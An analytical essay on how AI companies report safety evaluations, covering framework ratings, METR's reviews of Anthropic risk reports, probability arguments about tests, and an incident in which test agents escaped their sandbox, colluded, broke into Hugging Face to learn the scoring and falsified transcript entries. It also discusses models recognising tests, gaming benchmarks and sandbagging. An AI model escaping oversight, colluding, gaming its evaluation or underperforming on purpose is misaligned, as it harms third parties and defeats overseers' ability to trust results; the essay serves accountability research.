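Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) that a developer can publish every score without explaining why the scores are reassuring.

His main example from OpenAI is its finding that o3 fell just short of the biology threshold despite expert-level scores. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since written advice might not get a novice through the laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave that idea some support. But readers had to infer this reason and couldn't know whether OpenAI had relied on it.

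Google DeepMind explained its biology finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model did not "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks. The only results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, which can't show whether anyone gets through a bottleneck. It also mentioned open-ended testing, which may have been the basis for the finding. Stein-Perlman points out that readers could not tell whether the company thought Gemini was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. The expert scores that Reed and colleagues added make the first explanation hard to support from the published tests alone.

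Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not have dangerous cyber abilities, and named two sets of network challenges as its main indicators. On one set, the model solved the single easy challenge and one of three medium ones, whereas its predecessor had solved none of the four. On the other, Anthropic reported only "generally higher performance" than the predecessor, which had already passed two of the three challenges, so readers could not tell whether Opus 4 had passed all three. Anthropic did better with a separate set of challenges about exploiting software flaws, explaining that a model without those skills was unlikely to carry out an operation alone or to help an expert much, so failure would be reassuring.

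Stein-Perlman does not claim that these models were dangerous. In his example from Meta, other researchers repeated some of the company's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, but its tests had not shown this.

He wants companies to report how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thinks should be easy. He also wants better elicitation, which would take more resources. To explain why a low score is reassuring, though, a developer also has to defend its elicitation.

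### Predicting a company's decision from its framework

A framework ought to let readers predict the decisions that companies later report in system cards. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, conclude that the frameworks mostly don't allow this. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

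| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and unknown risks, and how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Tolerated risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits | 20% | 75% |

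Most companies could improve their governance a lot by copying other companies' practices. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the best practices combined score only 39%.

To predict whether a company will delay a release after a worrying result on a cyber test, a reader has to know how much risk the company tolerates, what it will do when risk exceeds that level, and who can overrule that response. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it tolerates. Most frameworks left serious steps such as a pause to the company's discretion and did not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors, so a reader would have to predict the competitors' behaviour too.

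Readers can't always rely on firm commitments either. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. A draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, released in August, omitted them. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a reader who had relied on the draft to predict xAI's actions would have been wrong.

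A better score does not guarantee that a company's release decisions will be predictable. OpenAI came second in this ranking, and a year later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for behaviour that its published thresholds don't cover. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

Besides covering only written commitments, the scores have other limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge:

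- They marked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. A company that set its thresholds far too high could still score well for having thresholds.
- The scoring involves judgment, although they publish their reasons for all 780 marks.
- SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.
- Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version.

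The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other ratings also count safety research and system cards. A small gap between two companies therefore means little. The low scores across the industry are more informative, though the benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from other industries with decades of practice.

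As of September 2026, AI companies still did not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that proposals for outside groups to verify and audit companies are premature without such claims. An auditor can confirm that a company did what it promised only if the promise was specific enough to check.

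### Reviewers who saw unpublished evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material that was not public. For an early review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how likely the tests were to reveal misbehaviour if the model was prone to it. Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests and behaved better during them. METR also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed,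 and suspected there was more.

This reverses the problem that Stein-Perlman described, in which a developer has to explain why a strong score on a virology test is not alarming. Here, the developer has to explain why good behaviour would continue outside the test. Cotra finds it hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports a broader doubt from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who considers it "very difficult" to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings tested. More detailed reporting would not remove these doubts, but it would let readers see how hard the developer had looked for signs that the model recognised its tests.

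In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, which relied on the survey of 16 employees. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but only 15 had said it did not, and one had never directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report.

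METR's larger objections were to the reasoning. It rated each main claim separately for the rigour of the argument, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement, which is a useful approach for anyone reviewing a chain. In an updated version of the review, METR agreed with four of five claims. It was uncertain about the fifth, that risk must be low if a model can't fully automate research, because AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. METR also objected that Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for all other research without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

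In both reviews, METR's agreement depended partly on what had happened after release. Several weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident about sabotage. Readers on the day of release had neither this evidence nor METR's access, so they had less reason to accept the findings.

The reviews also differ in how much METR could check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August 2026 Risk Report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. With only the report, reviewers can test the reasoning but have to take the underlying evidence on trust. For its November review of the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data.

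### Changes since 2025

Some of the gaps reviewers identified have narrowed. No report in the study by Reed and colleagues contained concrete falsification conditions, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores that would have changed its biology findings. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is also easier to trace than a list of tests. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report is organised by type of risk and threat model, and covers capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and the overall level of risk. A reader can therefore follow one scenario through several links in one place. thezvi also notes that the report describes the situation a month before publication, which he considers a long time at the present pace.

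Outside reviewers have gained some independence. Anthropic could veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it redacted nothing. For the November review, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information, which is close to what METR had wanted since May. But NPR found in September that evaluators still face a "lopsided power dynamic" because no uniform rules govern their work.

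Other changes are for the worse. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card lacks score thresholds for biology like those in Anthropic's 2025 cards. This is partly because the tests are saturated, but Anthropic still has to explain what replaced the thresholds.

More guidance on reporting tests exists now than in 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until March 2026 on a draft about running automated benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format and reveals systematic gaps by applying it to more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models. Those results come from AI benchmarks in general, so they don't show whether safety reports have improved since Reed and colleagues graded three of them. Reed and colleagues did have the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed.

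### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers can justify withholding test questions, and sometimes elicitation methods, because these details could help attackers. Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable. But security concerns don't justify leaving out the number of questions or the experts' scores, which are often already in the paper that introduced the test. They also don't justify failing to explain why a score is reassuring, since a developer can usually do so in general terms.

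Developers can also flag what they withhold, and under STREAM they lose no points for it if an independent party vouches for the missing details. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has its own rules for publishing results. It removes hazardous material from its reports and states whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable results. SecureBio also discloses its funding and its access to the model, information that Staufer and colleagues found in few earlier reports.

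Time pressure is a more sympathetic excuse for incomplete reporting. McCaslin and colleagues describe staff and outside testers working under intense pressure to meet commercial schedules. But 17 of STREAM's 28 criteria cover threat relevance, test construction and baselines. These mostly describe the test rather than the model, so a developer can write most of the answers before the model is ready and reuse them for the next one. McCaslin and colleagues also found that many criteria take only a few sentences to address. Time pressure does explain why reports contain little interpretation of the results, because the results arrive last. In that case the schedule is the problem, and a developer could show this by stating how many days its staff had.

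Companies can reply that they have better evidence than they publish, which is the hardest reply to assess. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be true of risk management in general, and METR's review of the February report on automated research is a rare case in which an outsider could check. METR found that the unpublished material Anthropic shared provided meaningful further evidence that the risk was lower, but METR still needed evidence from outside Anthropic before it could agree that the risk was very low. This is one finding about one company, which volunteered for the review. Companies that have never let an outsider compare their published and unpublished evidence may have a stronger case than Anthropic did, or a much weaker one.

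## What a broken link does to the conclusion

A gap in a system card can leave the conclusion almost intact or remove most of its support. Two calculations, both using illustrative numbers, help estimate the damage. One adds up doubts about separate links, and the other measures how much a good test result should reassure the reader.

### Six links at 95% each

Suppose a reader thinks that each of the six links in an assessment is 95% likely to hold. If the links fail independently, the chance that all six hold is only

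0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

Links often fail together. A developer that misjudged the hospital scenario probably also chose the wrong test and tried the wrong attacks on its safeguards. If all six links always failed together, the whole chain would have a 95% chance of holding. In the worst case, no two links fail together and the six 5% chances of failure add up to 30%, so the chain has at least a 70% chance of holding however the links depend on each other.

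One weak link lowers confidence in the conclusion more than several slight doubts do. If the links are independent, and one is only 50% likely to hold while the other five are each 95% likely, the whole chain has a 39% chance of holding. Raising the five strong links to 99% increases that to only 48%, while raising the weak one to 80% increases it to 62%. A developer with a well-run test but no argument for its score threshold would therefore gain more from working on the argument than from refining the test.

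These figures give the chance that the argument is sound, and a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is broken. Suppose a sound argument would guarantee safety, while a broken one would leave the reader's initial estimate of a 30% chance of danger unchanged. A 26% chance that the argument is broken then means about an 8% chance that the model is dangerous (0.26 × 0.3).

### Separate lines of evidence

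A developer can make up for a weak link by supporting the same conclusion with a second argument. If two complete arguments each have a 74% chance of being sound and fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 93% (1 − 0.26²).

Each argument has to be sufficient by itself. In the hospital example, a model's failure on the practice network is one reason to expect little extra harm. Records showing that hospitals restore their systems within a day would be another, because the group would then struggle to collect a ransom. A good test and a good score threshold are parts of the same argument, so neither can replace the other.

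The two arguments also have to fail for different reasons. If both start from the same scenario, but are otherwise independent, and that scenario is 95% likely to be right, the combined figure is 90%. If the scenario is only 50% likely to be right, extra tests cannot raise the figure above 50%. Running ten benchmarks with the same poor tools creates a similar problem.

In its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 finding, METR drew on the model's record in public use, which does not depend on how Anthropic worded its staff survey.

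### Putting numbers on a safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried both multiplying probabilities and adding up doubts on part of a safety case, which argues that an AI system lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, and for 95% confidence in all seven together, each needed 99.3%. They expect developers to find this very hard to reach, especially where a component depends on a judgment about the future. A full safety case would have many more components.

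For six links, the required figure for each is about 99.1%. By the standard used earlier for repeated attempts, showing an error rate that low would take about 350 comparable cases in a row without a mistake. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that, and outsiders have checked the reasoning for only a handful.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish confidence in an argument from any probability stated in the claim. They compare this confidence to judging, from a forecaster's record, that a prediction of sun is 95% reliable. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, it might have little confidence that its model poses no cyber risk, but much more confidence that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. A high confidence figure is therefore informative only alongside the exact claim.

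Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities by using language models to simulate a panel of experts, which would let outsiders repeat the estimate and inspect the reasoning. But a repeatable procedure can be consistently wrong. In the ransomware study described earlier, simulated experts' estimates sometimes differed from human experts' by a factor of more than ten.

Standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much assurance work is enough for a given level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves a safety case. They would rank each doubt by how much it would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove right and how much work it would take to resolve. They also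 want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. Ranking doubts seems the best use of the numbers, because rough estimates can identify the weakest link but can't show that a release is acceptable.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives how much a test result should change an estimate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A test clears 90% of the safe models, or 630 of 700. How much a pass should change the 30% estimate depends on how many of the 300 dangerous models the test also clears.

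| Quality of the test | Dangerous models cleared, out of 300 | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of dangerous models | 30 | 5% (30 / 660) |
| Catches only 50%, because of poor elicitation | 150 | 19% (150 / 780) |
| Has no bearing on the scenario | 270 | 30% (270 / 900) |

In the last row, the test clears dangerous models as often as safe ones, so a pass changes nothing.

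A system card might report the same pass in all three cases. A reader who can't tell them apart, and considers them equally likely, should treat the test as catching half of dangerous models (the average of 90%, 50% and 10%) and conclude that the model has a 19% chance of being dangerous. A developer with good reason to believe that its test belongs in the first row can conclude 5%. If the system card leaves out that reason, the reader is left with the higher estimate even if the developer did everything right.

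Poor elicitation can easily cause a loss this large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cyber test on which better tools raised an older model's first-attempt score from 5% to 71%. The original test would have cleared the model under any threshold between those two scores.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on its abilities, because no principled method shows whether testers have found them all. If they are right, no developer can fully justify the 90% in the first row. The objection is strongest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly when tested. To assess misuse, testers only have to draw out more of the model's abilities than misusers could. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible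 in principle, though they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell short.

A developer can still collect evidence about how many dangerous models its test would catch. For example, it could mix several models that it knows have the dangerous ability with others that lack it, give them all to testers, and count how many dangerous models the testers wrongly clear. This would replace a guess with a measurement for the abilities in the scenario, but it would not cover abilities that nobody has thought of.

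### Breaks that inflate safety, inflate danger or hide the reasoning

The six links differ in what a break conceals and in which direction it tends to push the conclusion.

| Broken link | What the reader can't work out | Likely effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario to capability | Whether the tested ability is the one the attackers lack | Inflates safety or danger |
| 2. Capability to test | What a pass or fail shows about the ability | Inflates safety if elicitation is poor or the test is too hard; inflates danger if it is too easy |
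| 3. Test to score threshold | Whether the score is worrying | Inflates safety if the developer picks a convenient threshold afterwards; inflates danger if the threshold is needlessly strict |
| 4. Result to finding | Which evidence the finding depends on | Inflates safety if the developer dropped bad results; otherwise hides the reasoning |
| 5. Finding to safeguards | How much harm the safeguards prevent | Inflates safety if readers assume that the safeguards suffice |
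| 6. Safeguards to decision | How much risk the developer accepted, and what would change the decision | Hides the reasoning |

A break in the first link can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the hospital group's real obstacle is getting into a first machine, the network test would understate the risk from a model that could get the group in but fails the test, and overstate the risk from a model that excels inside networks but can't help anyone get into one.

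A test that is too easy mainly wastes effort. If it still catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags half of the safe ones, a flagged model has a 44% chance of being dangerous, compared with 79% for the test in the first row of the earlier table. The developer can still use the test to clear models, since only about 8% of the cleared models would be dangerous, and can follow up each flag with a harder test.

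The fifth link matters most when an assessment has found the model dangerous. In the hospital example, experts expect 20 extra attacks a year without safeguards. If the developer lists its safeguards but hasn't estimated what share of those attacks they would stop, the remaining number could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

If the release decision isn't recorded, outsiders can't dispute how much risk the developer accepted or notice later that its reasons no longer apply, though the missing record doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

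Developers have a reason to look for errors that inflate danger, but an error that inflates safety may stay hidden until something goes wrong.

### Tracing back from the Hugging Face break-in

After an incident, a reader can start from the harm and look for the scenario, test or threshold that should have covered it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it did not intend to release. Agents, which are models working with software tools, escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated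 scoring worked.

OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. Testing this way makes a passing result more reassuring, but here it also made the test more dangerous. The harm occurred before there was a release decision to make.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers part of the scenario. Its entry for the High cyber threshold describes models that might get around sandboxing (the isolation of a test environment) or monitoring. The stated danger is that OpenAI could lose its ability to track and reduce other risks. The entry doesn't mention a break-in at another company. The framework also focuses on severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the break-in caused far less harm than that.

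The framework's scenario also depends on a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI classed this ability as a Research Category, an area where it was still developing its threat models and testing methods. It did not create a test of how readily models attack infrastructure during this kind of cyber evaluation until after the incident.

Once a model reached the High threshold, the framework required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The July tests were certainly large, with tens of thousands of agents, but it is reasonable to doubt that a test counts as deployment. During development, the framework required security controls at the High level but broader safeguards only at the Critical level. A developer may need to run dangerous tests to find out whether a model has reached the Critical level.

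The framework anticipated an escape but tied the most relevant safeguards to a later stage. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, but objected that the framework gave little detail on how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI describes its practices in both the Preparedness Framework and its governance framework, so a gap in one does not prove that the company had no plan for the risk.

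OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI estimates that its newer system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that an effective safeguard was feasible and that nobody had required it for these tests.

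Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of test environments. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the same kind of evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A written rule to halt a test whenever agents make unapproved contact with each other or the internet, similar to a reversal condition for a release, would have taken that decision away from them.

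The incident also damaged the evidence that the tests were meant to provide. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, no model can honestly score above 78%, so a threshold of 80% would clear every model. These tasks also seem to have contributed to the break-in, since they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Because the agents shared what they found, their attempts were no longer independent. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

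California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a further allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In its report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

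The published record supports a view between these positions. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that training and internal use of a powerful model could themselves lead to a loss of control, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed escape from a sandbox. Neither document described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents working together. Outsiders can tell what had been described in advance only because both documents are dated and state their scenarios.

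A developer could close the gap by requiring a separate chain of reasons for the decision to start a dangerous test. In November, OpenAI said it now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and that it has its strongest models try to break out of its research environments. A failed escape attempt is also a passed test, so its value as evidence depends on how often the same attempt would succeed if the environment had a weakness. If the testing models miss half the weaknesses, or hold back, a run of failed attempts will make the environment look safer than it is.
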